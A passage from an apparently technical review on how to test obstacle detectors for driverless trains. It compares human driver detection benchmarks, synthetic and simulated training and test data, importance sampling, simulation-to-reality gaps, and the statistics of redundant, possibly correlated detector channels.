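European rules allow a manufacturer to use the human driver as the reference for a technical system, so researchers have run the same kind of experiment on drivers. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, tested 18 drivers in a simulator at the Technical University of Berlin and 25 in one at the German Aerospace Center. They used simulators because they consider such experiments impractical and hazardous on real tracks. Tagiew and Balaji describe the resulting open dataset, ATOSenseData, which contains 711 measurements.

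The drivers drove at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Occasionally a cube appeared about 800 m ahead on a straight section, and the driver sounded the horn when they saw it. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm wide, and either orange, like a German railway safety jacket, or a less conspicuous brown. The researchers used cubes instead of human figures to avoid traumatising the drivers.

Drivers' average reaction times ranged from 1.1 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the conditions. The size of the cube had the largest effect. Drivers also took about 25% longer to notice brown cubes than orange ones. They took about 2.4 times as long to react at 40 km/h as at 100 km/h, and Cogan and colleagues suggest that drivers watch the track more closely at higher speeds. The paper also mentions a simpler explanation, which is that a cube grows faster in the driver's view when the train moves faster. At 100 km/h the train travels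 2.5 times as far per second, so the drivers noticed the cubes at nearly the same distance at both speeds.

The next table compares the simulator results with the field experiments and accident statistics that Tagiew and Balaji collected. The simulator distances are derived from the reaction times in Berlin at 100 km/h with a common German train protection system.

| Object | Typical distance at detection | Source of the data |
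|---|---|---|
| Orange cube, 90 cm | 640 m | Berlin simulator |
| Brown cube, 90 cm | 580 m | Berlin simulator |
| Person in a safety jacket, day | 400 m | German field experiments |
| Adult-sized target, day | 323 m | Russian field experiments |
| Car, day | 300 m | German field experiments |
| Person, day | 240 m | German field experiments |
| Child-sized target, day | 186 m | Russian field experiments |
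| Person or car, night | under 60 m | German field experiments |
| Fallen tree | 60 m | Japanese accident statistics |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | Japanese accident statistics |

The distances measured in the simulators are probably longer than drivers would achieve in real service. The drivers knew that cubes would appear, had a clear view, drove for about half an hour at a time instead of a full shift, and did not have to decide whether a cube was dangerous. The Aerospace Center's simulator made the task even easier. A 90 cm cube at 800 m should span about 3.9 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), but it spanned 6.7 there, as if it were only about 460 m away. In the Berlin simulator, it spanned 3.8.

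The Japanese figures err in the other direction, because an obstacle that a driver sees early enough does not appear in accident statistics.

Even if the driver brakes instantly, a train that decelerates as in the earlier braking example can stop within 240 m only if it is travelling at 66 km/h or less, and within 60 m only at 33 km/h or less.

### The missing misses

ATOSenseData records how quickly drivers reacted but not how often they failed to react. Tagiew and Balaji point out that neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of missed cubes, and that this number can hardly be zero.

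The experiment's design limits how high the drivers' miss rate could be. Each Berlin driver was due to meet 17 cubes and each driver at the Aerospace Center 18, for a total of 756. The dataset has 711 measurements, so 45 (6%) are missing. If all 45 were misses, the drivers missed 6% of the cubes. If none were, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

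At least some of the 45 have other causes. Milius, Cogan and colleagues (2025) removed 19 of the 306 Berlin data points because of wrong reaction timestamps or technical faults, according to the project's final report, *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit*. They do not state whether a driver's failure to press the horn could have produced a wrong timestamp. Checking the raw data, which the dataset also includes, could settle this.

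The project also showed videos of the approaches to 70 people who were not train drivers. Milius and colleagues excluded 154 responses, about 14% of those otherwise usable, because the participant had pressed the key before the cube appeared or after the train had passed it. Excluding them makes sense in a study of reaction times, but a study of miss rates would need to keep the late responses and count them separately from the early ones.

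### Collisions that drivers avoid

Accident records cover real obstacles and real working days, but they omit the obstacles for which the driver stopped in time. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to estimate how common these are. It assumes that obstacles are equally common in all conditions, and that a driver can never stop in time at night or on a curve. Under these assumptions, every obstacle at night or on a curve causes an accident, so the accident rate in those conditions equals the obstacle rate. If the accident rate is lower on straight track by day, the difference is the rate of obstacles for which drivers stopped in time.

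They had a list of 921 accidents in one European region between January 2022 and January 2024, of which 611 had a usable location.

| Conditions | Share of train running | Share of accidents | Accidents relative to running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, straight track | 41.6% | 33.7% | 0.81 |
| Day, curve | 26.8% | 28.6% | 1.07 |
| Night, straight track | 19.2% | 22.1% | 1.15 |
| Night, curve | 12.4% | 15.6% | 1.25 |

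The relative accident rate for the last three rows together is 1.13. The rate on straight track by day is 0.81, which is 28% lower, so drivers avoid an estimated 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Only 41.6% of running takes place in those conditions, so drivers avoid about 12% of collisions overall.

The estimate is very sensitive to the assumption about obstacles. If obstacles were 20% more common on straight track by day than elsewhere, the estimate would rise from 28% to 40%. If they were 20% less common, it would fall to about 11%. Either is possible, since trespassers and wild animals are active at different times. The confidence interval does not include this uncertainty.

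The assumption about curves is doubtful too. Lahneche and colleagues classified track as curved up to a radius of 10 km, and a driver can see a long way on such a gentle curve in open country. If drivers avoid some collisions on curves, the method underestimates their performance. On the other hand, the list appears to include stones thrown at trains, which no driver could avoid. Four of the six authors work for Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low human benchmark, but they publish their assumptions and say these need checking.

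The 12% does not measure how often drivers detect a person, since they often notice one too late to stop. It also does not account for any benefit from sounding the horn or braking late.

### How a human yardstick changes the size of the test

Suppose drivers fail to notice one obstacle in 100 within some agreed distance. This assumed rate lies between the limits of 0.4% and 6% from the simulators. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than this, a tester needs about 300 encounters without a miss, compared with 2.5 million for the freight-train target. If the detector has to match drivers separately in each of twenty conditions, such as combinations of light, weather and posture, the total rises to 6,000.

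A team could stage this many encounters. At one every ten minutes for eight hours a day, 300 would take just over six days and 6,000 would take 125 working days, not counting the wait for suitable weather.

Even a detector that is ten times better than the limit has only about a 0.2% chance of passing all twenty zero-failure tests, although it passes any single one 74% of the time. The tester could get the same confidence by allowing three misses in 775 encounters for each condition. The same detector would then pass all twenty tests about 85% of the time, but the team would need 15,500 encounters, or about 320 working days.

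Measuring the drivers could take almost as much work. Estimating a miss rate of 1% to within 20% requires about 96 misses, and therefore about 9,600 encounters with human drivers, more than 13 times the number of measurements in ATOSenseData. The estimate must be precise because the length of the detector's test depends on it. Testing the detector takes 50 encounters per condition if drivers miss 6% of obstacles, but 3,000 if they miss 0.1%.

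The fairest comparison would test the drivers and the detector with the same dolls on the same track, without the drivers knowing when to expect a doll. If the drivers' miss rate came from orange cubes on a screen and the detector's from dolls on a track, the difference might reflect the obstacles rather than the ability to detect them.

### Whether matching drivers is enough

Human drivers set a low standard for preventing collisions. Based on Lahneche and colleagues' figures, a train that never detected anything would have only about 13% more collisions than one with a driver. At night, a detector that noticed people at 60 m would match the drivers in the German field experiments but prevent hardly any collisions on a fast line.

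It is also far below the standard that engineers usually set for safety equipment. By the paper's estimate of traffic, the 921 accidents happened in about 800,000 hours of train running, or one every 870 hours. The freight-train target allows one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, because many of the accidents involved animals or trees and would have happened with any driver. But even if only one accident in a hundred was due to a driver's failure to detect something, the rate of such failures would be more than 100 times the target.

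The case for accepting the human standard is that railway safety today depends mostly on keeping people and vehicles off the track, and little on drivers seeing obstacles. Driverless trains do not change that. Lahneche and colleagues argue that expectations for automatic trains should take account of how few collisions drivers can avoid. A much stricter requirement might lead a railway to reject a detector and keep drivers who see less at night than it does.

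This argument is sound as long as the detector matches drivers in every important condition, not just on average. In the simulators, differences between drivers accounted for only 22% of the variation that the test conditions did not explain. The rest came from the same driver reacting faster to one cube than to another, so a driver who is slow to notice one person may well notice the next quickly. But if a neural network cannot recognise people lying down, every train in the fleet will miss them every time, even if the network's overall miss rate is as low as a driver's.

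An approval body could therefore treat human performance in each condition as the minimum and ask for better performance where sensors make it possible. Darkness is the clearest case, because drivers notice people at less than 60 m and a thermal camera does not depend on visible light.

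## Simulated and synthetic obstacles

A simulator can produce dense fog, or a person lying in front of a moving train, on demand and at no risk to anyone. It also lets the tester repeat an approach with only one detail changed, such as the colour of a coat. The labels are exact because the software sets each object's position. R2DATO's *Perform Simulation with Initial Implementation of the Data Factory* (2025) describes synthetic sensor data as essential for training and validating the neural networks of automated trains.

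Engineers use artificial data in four ways. They train networks on rendered images, insert virtual obstacles into real recordings, simulate whole drives including the sensor readings, or bypass the sensors and feed deliberate perception errors to the rest of the vehicle. Poor images do limited harm in training, because a later test on real data will show whether the detector improved, but in testing they can make an unsafe detector look safe.

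### Rendered images for training

In *SynDRA*, D'Amico, Nesti and colleagues (2025) describe a railway dataset they rendered with Unreal Engine 5, a video game engine. They took railway and road routes from OpenStreetMap and terrain heights from a Bavarian map service, then added trees, buildings and railway equipment from 3D model libraries. A simulated train ran in both directions through four landscapes, each 4 km by 4 km, in morning, afternoon and evening light and in rain and fog. The engine records which object each pixel belongs to, so every image is fully labelled. However, the virtual cameras' images are 1,920 pixels wide and cover 90 degrees, so a person 800 m away is less than one pixel wide.

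The team tested the synthetic images on segmentation, a task in which a network assigns each pixel to a class such as railway, pole or sky. They trained two networks on 15, 25 or 50 real images from RailSem19, with and without 200 synthetic ones, and tested them on 5,000 other real images. Adding the synthetic images clearly helped when there were 15 or 25 real ones, but made little difference when there were 50. In a second task, finding the train's own track in OSDaR23 images, the synthetic images helped until there were about 2,000 real training images. D'Amico and colleagues note that SynDRA looks much more like OSDaR23 than RailSem19 does. The value of synthetic images therefore seems to depend heavily on how closely they resemble real images of the line where the detector will work.

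Neither task involved obstacles. In *Towards Railway Domain Adaptation for LiDAR-based 3D Detection*, Diaz, D'Amico and colleagues (2025) extended SynDRA with seven level crossings and a station, where vehicles, people, fallen trees or rocks block the track. They cut regions out of the synthetic scans, or out of real road scans from the robotaxi company Waymo, and pasted them into real railway scans. They trained a lidar detector on several such mixtures and tested it on 160 real frames from OSDaR23. The table gives average precision for three-dimensional boxes at different overlap thresholds.

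| Training data | People, 0.25 | People, 0.5 | Cars, 0.5 | Cars, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic railway only | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real road only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real railway only | 51.6 | 20.2 | 48.3 | 20.7 |
| Real railway and synthetic railway | 54.7 | 29.6 | 66.3 | 1.7 |
| Real railway and real road | 63.7 | 32.9 | 69.8 | 1.6 |
| All three | 70.4 | 35.7 | 59.6 | 0.7 |

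Without real railway data, the detector failed almost completely. Synthetic data improved its scores for detecting people, but real road data improved them more, even though it shows no railways. The road dataset is more than 30 times as large as the synthetic one. Diaz and colleagues suspect that the simulated lidar had too little noise and that the human figures were too simple.

Part of the gain may come from longer training. The detectors trained on mixtures went through two stages of 20 passes each, while the detector trained only on real railway data had 20 passes in total. After the first stage, the detector trained on the mixture with synthetic data scored 24.9 for people at an overlap of 0.5, having made about half of its final gain.

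The sharp drop in the score for cars at the strictest overlap threshold probably matters little. The boxes fitted as well as before when seen from above, so the error must be mostly in their height, and a train brakes for a car regardless of its height.

The engine labels even people whom the simulated lidar hits with only a few points. To match real datasets, Diaz and colleagues kept only objects with at least five lidar points. This removed many of the distant people whom human annotators tend to miss.

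Road researchers have found similar limits. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Detectors trained only on data from the driving simulator CARLA did poorly in real traffic, and adding even a little real data improved them markedly. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that such drops in performance are common and attributes them to differences in objects, backgrounds, sensors and scene composition.

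### Virtual obstacles in real recordings

A developer can keep the real background and render only the obstacle, as Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) did with OSDaR23 in *OSDaR-AR*. They merged the lidar scans of a sequence into one map of the scene and used a network to find the track, platforms and masts in it. Next, they built a simplified copy of the scene in Unreal Engine 5, put an obstacle on the copied track and moved a virtual camera along the path of the real one. Then they cut the rendered obstacle out of the virtual images, matched its brightness to the recording, blurred it slightly and pasted it into the real frames. They also corrected the lidar scans for the points that the obstacle would block.

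The dataset has six virtual objects: a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse and an Indian elephant. Each appears in three real 100-frame sequences from OSDaR23, for a total of 1,800 frames. These are the only sequences in OSDaR23 in which the train moves for that long.

The rendered obstacle stays in place only if the virtual camera follows the real one closely. Nesti and colleagues checked this with a landmark in each sequence, such as the corner of a sign. With their corrected train positions, the rendered landmark was on average 19 to 77 pixels away from the real one, and this error changed by 1 to 6 pixels from frame to frame. A constant offset can be harmless if the obstacle still lies between the rails, but jitter is a worse problem when testing a detector that compares successive frames.

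Nesti and colleagues did not test an obstacle detector on the sequences. Finding the obstacle in all 18 would be weak evidence for a detector, since the sequences share only three backgrounds. A detector might also respond to traces of the pasting. A tester could check for this by pasting in a rendered patch of empty ballast and seeing whether the detector raises an alarm.

*SynRailObs* (Guo and Rambach, 2025) describes a quicker method, in which an image-generating model draws obstacles into railway photographs from written prompts. This method doesn't require 3D models, but the shadows, lighting and scale remain noticeably wrong. Wrong scale is a particular problem on a railway, because a person drawn at twice the right size is as easy to detect as one at half the distance. Few of the backgrounds show darkness or heavy rain, because people rarely post such pictures on social media.

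### Simulated drives

Full simulation renders everything the sensors would record and lets the vehicle drive through the scene. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) from the US standards institute NIST used CARLA to test how well five detectors find a stop sign as a simulated car approaches it at 30 mph. The detectors' average score had to reach 0.75 before the car was within its dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 m.

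One simulation study of sign detection varied cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun, with three values each, and combined these with four levels of obstruction, for a total of 972 drives (3⁵ × 4). A further 1,056 drives used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Among the weather conditions, fog and a low sun harmed detection most. On a clear day, a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign kept the average detection score near zero at the stopping distance, and the score passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m. In rain at night, the score rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and then rose again.

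To check these results, the team drove a real car towards a stop sign twice, with a person partly blocking the sign. At 10 mph, the average score rose above 0.75 about 28 m from the sign, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and then recovered. At 25 mph, the score stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 m. Late detection and sudden drops had also occurred in the simulator, and Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the simulated findings accurately reflect real-world robustness.

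Two drives can't support that conclusion. They show that both kinds of failure happen in reality, but not how often or in which conditions. Neither drive included fog, which was among the most harmful conditions in simulation. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather, is not photorealistic and produces sharp images at speeds where a real camera's images would blur. Fog may therefore have ranked as especially harmful partly because of how CARLA renders it.

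### Injected perception errors

Engineers can answer some questions without images. For example, to find out whether the vehicle still stops in time if the detector loses a car for half a second, an engineer can deliberately corrupt the simulator's exact list of objects and pass it to the software that plans the vehicle's movements.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) simulates a car that has to cross a street while five cars approach from the side. About 1% of the 8,695 runs without injected errors ended in a collision. Another 9,661 runs had injected errors, and the table gives their odds of a collision relative to the runs without them.

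| Injected error | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|
| Missed car | × 5.2 |
| Blind region | × 4.9 |
| Wrong direction | × 2.5 |
| Car that does not exist | × 2.2 |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 s | × 1.8 |
| Wrong distance | × 1.5 (could be chance) |

These figures understate the effect of a lasting miss. In half of the conditions, the software injected the error either for the whole run or not at all. The probability of injection ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so about four-fifths of those runs had no injected error. In the other conditions, the software randomized the injection separately in each cycle of about 15 milliseconds, so a car that vanished for one cycle soon reappeared.

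Nascimento and colleagues chose the error rates instead of measuring them on a detector. Their method can show which errors a vehicle tolerates and which ones a detector test should therefore look for. To obtain a collision rate, an engineer would have to multiply the consequences of each error by its real frequency, including data on how long misses last and whether they affect the same people each time.

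### Making rare failures common

Simulation does not remove the need for large numbers of trials. If a system fails once in a million journeys, an estimate with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million simulated journeys. Importance sampling shortens this by making dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator and giving each resulting failure less weight:

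estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated journeys, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if journey xᵢ ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of journey xᵢ is p in service and q in the simulator. Testers use the same principle to reweight a test set that contains too much fog.

Suppose a train meets a person lying on the track in fog once in 100,000 journeys, and the system fails in one out of ten of these encounters. It then fails once in a million journeys. If the tester sets the simulator to produce the encounter in one journey out of ten, the system fails about 100 times in 10,000 journeys. Each failure is weighted by the encounter's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹, or 1/10,000. The estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/10,000)/10,000, which is again one in a million. Simulating the encounter at its real frequency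 would take 10,000 times as many journeys to reach the same precision.

The weight includes the assumed real frequency of the encounter. If people actually lie on the track in fog once in 10,000 journeys, rather than the assumed once in 100,000, the true failure rate is one in 100,000, but the simulation still gives one in a million. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

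The saving also depends on knowing beforehand which situations are dangerous. Suppose one of the 100 failures happened in a situation that the tester had made only 100 times as frequent as in service. Its weight would be 1/100, about as much as the other 99 failures together, so it alone would nearly double the estimate. Failures in ordinary situations therefore make the result unstable.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to road traffic by training simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, which sped up testing by orders of magnitude. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and proposes two tests for an independent assessor. One resembles a driving examination, with set tasks such as reacting to a pedestrian. The other estimates a crash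 rate from simulated traffic. At each critical moment, the software picks the surrounding car most likely to cause a crash and makes it behave dangerously more often.

To find that car, the software uses a model of a human driver's reactions in place of the vehicle under test. This is a weakness for testing detectors, because a neural network may miss a person whom any driver would see, in a situation that the driver model rates as harmless. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

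*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed 6 of the 14 set tasks. Its estimated crash rate, based on about 3,500 laps in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test town, was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶.

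Before the test, simulated human drivers in the same traffic crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, very close to the real rate. This was expected, because the method adjusts the drivers' error probabilities until the simulated crashes match the statistics. This match doesn't show that the simulated traffic would cause a different kind of vehicle to crash at the right rate.

Autoware also crashed too often to be a hard test of the speedup from importance sampling. Without it, observing 100 crashes would have taken about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver.

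Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the car the exact positions of all other road users, so their study did not test a detector. The car still hit the pedestrian in 79% of the runs in which one crossed away from a crosswalk, which means that even a detector that missed no obstacles would not have made it safe.

Some simulated collisions are not the vehicle's fault. If a person steps onto the track 100 m ahead of a train at 120 km/h, the train will still be travelling at about 112 km/h when it reaches them, even if it brakes at once. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a crash against a car only if a model of a careful driver would have avoided it. Their scenario generator aims for such crashes, and 88.7% of the crashes it produced were avoidable, about twice the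 share for the best existing generator they compared. The choice of driver model matters, because only 73.8% were avoidable under all three models they tried. For trains, Tagiew proposes measuring detection distance, which would avoid much of this difficulty.

### Comparing simulated and real misses

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the simulation-to-reality gap as the difference between something obtained in simulation and its real counterpart. A simulated image can look convincing to people and still affect a network differently from a real one. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, examines whether the gap can be measured and whether it changes the test's conclusion. For an obstacle detector, that conclusion depends mainly on the obstacles it misses.

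*A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) reports that a detector of machine parts on an assembly line, trained only on synthetic images, missed 1.5% of the parts in synthetic test images and 24.5% in real ones. A test on synthetic images alone would have understated the miss rate on real images by a factor of about 16. The gap may be smaller for a detector trained on real images, because it has not learned the simulator's peculiarities.

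A detector may have the same overall miss rate in simulation and in reality but miss obstacles in different situations. Testers therefore need matched pairs, each consisting of a real scene and its simulated copy. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses real street images and synthetic versions that follow the same camera path frame by frame. The same networks process both versions with all settings fixed, so any difference in their output comes from the images. However, none of the three networks detects obstacles. One steers, and the other two mark the drivable area and the lane lines.

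*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered scenes of a car's interior in a real car, with three people and a baby doll. In 89% of comparisons, the system was either right in both versions or wrong in both. The researchers regard this agreement rate as high enough for early testing.

A high agreement rate can hide poor agreement on misses. Suppose a detector misses 50 people in 1,000 real encounters and 50 in the simulated copies, but only 5 people are missed in both. It finds 905 people in both versions, so the agreement rate is (905 + 5)/1,000, or 91%. Yet the simulation reproduces only a tenth of the real misses. Testers should report the share of real misses that also occur in simulation.

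Matched pairs also limit how strong a claim the simulation can support. Every real miss either occurs in the simulated copy as well or does not, so

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of real misses that the simulation does not reproduce

Suppose a team stages 300 encounters on a test track, copies each one in the simulator and finds no real miss that the simulator failed to reproduce. By the zero-failure rule, the last term could still be as high as 1%. Even if the team then runs a billion simulated encounters without a miss, it will have shown only that the real detector misses at most about 1% of obstacles. To support the freight-train target this way, the team would need about 2.5 million matched pairs, which would require as many real encounters as a test without simulation.

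To claim more, the team must assume that the simulator is also accurate where nobody has compared it with reality. That assumption is more plausible for a gradual effect, such as a person becoming smaller with distance, than for a coat pattern that happens to cause a detection error. For a target of a few per cent, a few hundred pairs are enough if they represent the conditions in service.

### Obstacles that nobody modelled

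The importance sampling formula works only if the simulator can produce every situation that can cause a failure. OSDaR-AR, for example, includes an elephant but no mattress. An obstacle that nobody has modelled has a probability q of zero, so no number of trials will reveal the omission, as with the Bremen group's image database.

Simulation can still reveal unexpected failures with familiar objects. Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout when another car edged in from a particular position relative to it, and its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. A railway simulator might show that a detector loses a person between two masts on a curve, even if nobody had thought to test that arrangement.

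Developers have to learn about new kinds of obstacle from sources outside the simulator, such as drivers' reports, accident records or cameras on trains in service. Once somebody has reported a mattress on the line, a developer can render it at hundreds of distances, in any light, folded or flat, and test every later version of the detector on the same scenes.

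## Redundant channels: testing the parts instead of the whole

The tests so far treat the detector as one unit that has to meet the whole safety target. A train could instead carry two detectors, called channels, and brake when either one reports an obstacle. It then fails to react only if both channels miss the obstacle. If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss one in a million. The tester then only has to show that each channel misses no more than one in 1,000.

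### The square root of the target

If the system may miss an obstacle with probability p, each of two independent channels may miss with probability √p, and each of three with the cube root of p. Every channel gets its own test, and each test could pass a bad channel by luck. The tester therefore divides the permitted error α among the n channels, and each channel needs

−ln(α/n)/p^(1/n)

trials without a miss. The freight-train target allowed a miss probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, which took 2.5 million encounters to demonstrate at 95% confidence. With two channels, each may miss one obstacle in about 900, and 3,400 encounters are enough if both channels observe the same ones. With three, each may miss one in 94, and 385 encounters are enough. A team that stages 48 encounters a day would need about 70 working days for two channels and 8 for three.

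For cars, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent channels reduce their low case from 1.5 trillion labelled frames to 52 million, and three reduce it to 1.5 million. The 1.5 million figure omits the division of α, and their formula gives 2.1 million.

These results depend on whether the tester counts failures per kilometre or per frame. Gottschalk and colleagues in effect count them per kilometre, so the system counts as failing if both channels fail anywhere in the same kilometre. If both had to fail in the same frame, the formula would give 5 million frames instead of 52 million.

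Counting errors over a very short unit of time gives unrealistic results. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) considers three identical sensors that take 20 measurements a second, in a system that fails when at least two of them are wrong at once. Under the paper's formula for independent errors, the system meets a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour even if each sensor makes an error every 20 hours. But a sensor that misses a person usually does so for many measurements in a row, so another sensor is more likely to miss the same person during that time. For a train, it is safer to count errors over the whole encounter.

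### When both channels miss the same people

The failure correlation ρ measures how strongly the channels' misses coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both channels always miss the same obstacles. If each channel misses with probability p, both miss with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Berk and colleagues point out that, for small p, ρ is roughly the probability that one channel misses an obstacle that the other has missed. Even a small ρ matters, because p² is so small. The table shows how ρ affects two channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and how many encounters the freight-train target requires if the tester already knows ρ.

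| Correlation | Both channels miss, per million obstacles | Permitted miss rate per channel, freight train | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 900 | 3,400 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1 in 8,400 | 31,000 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 1 in 83,000 | 310,000 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1 in 420,000 | 1.5 million |

At a correlation of 0.01, Gottschalk and colleagues' 52 million frames become 36.9 billion. They remark that correlations this low are rare in nature.

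The tester also has to prove that the correlation is low, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of trials N, so showing that ρ is no larger than √p takes N ≈ z²/p trials, where z² ranges from 2.7 to 13.8 depending on the confidence level. Testing the whole system directly under the zero-failure rule takes 3/p to 9.2/p trials.

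The same result follows from counting misses. For the freight train with two independent channels, the tester has to show that the second channel misses at most one in 900 of the obstacles the first misses. By the zero-failure rule, that takes about 2,700 obstacles missed by the first channel. The first channel misses only one obstacle in 900, so collecting them takes 2.5 million encounters. Aiming for a different correlation doesn't help. If the tester accepts a higher one, each channel has to miss fewer obstacles, which makes its misses harder to collect.

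The square-root argument therefore saves data only if the evidence that the channels are independent comes from outside the test, for example from the physics of the sensors or the way the developers built the channels.

### How similar are the errors of two networks?

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether separate development makes errors independent. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) or ten kinds of animals and vehicles in tiny colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks in each pair had the same or different training images, architectures and methods of setting the starting values.

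When models were trained on the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to 0.58 and 0.65, but also lowered average accuracy from 91% to 90% for letters and from 72% to 66% for photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting values made almost no difference.

They also divided the test images into eight equal groups by how certain the networks were. For networks trained on separate images, the correlation was 0.23 to 0.28 in the least certain group and at least 0.99 in the most certain. If the same holds for obstacle detectors, the second channel would help least with confident errors, which are also the hardest to notice. But wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because two networks that both gave the right answer would both be counted as wrong.

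Next, Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed each network away from the other's mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. The pair's combined answers were most accurate with a mild penalty, which gave a correlation of around 0.5 and improved combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. In groups of five networks, a strong enough penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but this also lowered accuracy. A different penalty, applied to the correlation itself, made it negative but improved the combined answers only slightly.

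Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When five networks each received an image of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was below 0.3 without any penalty. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that this kind of redundancy would reduce the required test data by a factor of ten at most.

Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy tasks. The networks classified small images without having to find anything in a scene, and they made errors far more often than a safety channel is allowed to. Five views of one digit are also more alike than a camera image and a radar echo. The experiments still show that a developer can't assume independence just because two teams used different data and different network designs.

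### Six camera channels on a freight train

The Bremen design for freight trains relies on independence between cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues combine three modules, each with two channels. They recommend that one channel in each module use a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear.

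They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, a module misses 0.04², or 0.16%, and all three modules miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.0016³. At two critical encounters every 24 hours, this gives

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than the target of 10⁻⁷. The paper gives the hazard rate of a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own formula, (2/24) × 0.0016, gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the final result.

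Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a detector is already certifiable for freight trains at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone. Peleska and colleagues repeat this claim, but do not think it is feasible today to assure the safety of driverless high-speed passenger trains.

If the correlation between a module's two channels were 0.5, the module would miss 0.0016 + 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 2.1% of obstacles, 13 times as many as if the channels were independent. Misses could also be correlated between modules, since all six channels depend on visible light. Berk and colleagues use the beta-binomial distribution, in which every channel has the same probability p of missing an obstacle and every pair of channels has the same correlation ρ. The probability that all six miss is then the product of (pS + i)/(S + i) for i from 0 to 5, where S = (1 − ρ)/ρ. The next table applies this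 model to the Bremen design.

| Correlation | Misses by one module | Hazard rate per hour, correlation only within modules | Hazard rate per hour, correlation among all six channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.20% | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 0.54% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the modules are independent, the design meets its target as long as the correlation between channels within each module is at most about 0.24. If all six channels are correlated, the limit is about 0.03. For networks that process the same images, Gottschalk and colleagues reached correlations that low only by adding special penalties during training, which either reduced accuracy or brought little benefit. They did not compare a network with conventional image processing, which may well make different errors.

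### Testing independence by comparing pixels

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether a module's two channels are independent rather than assuming it. Both channels process the same images, and an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. The tester then applies a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical dependence, to the two sets of pixels. If the tester finds a dependence, the developers retrain or restructure the network. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the two channels' misses are also independent.

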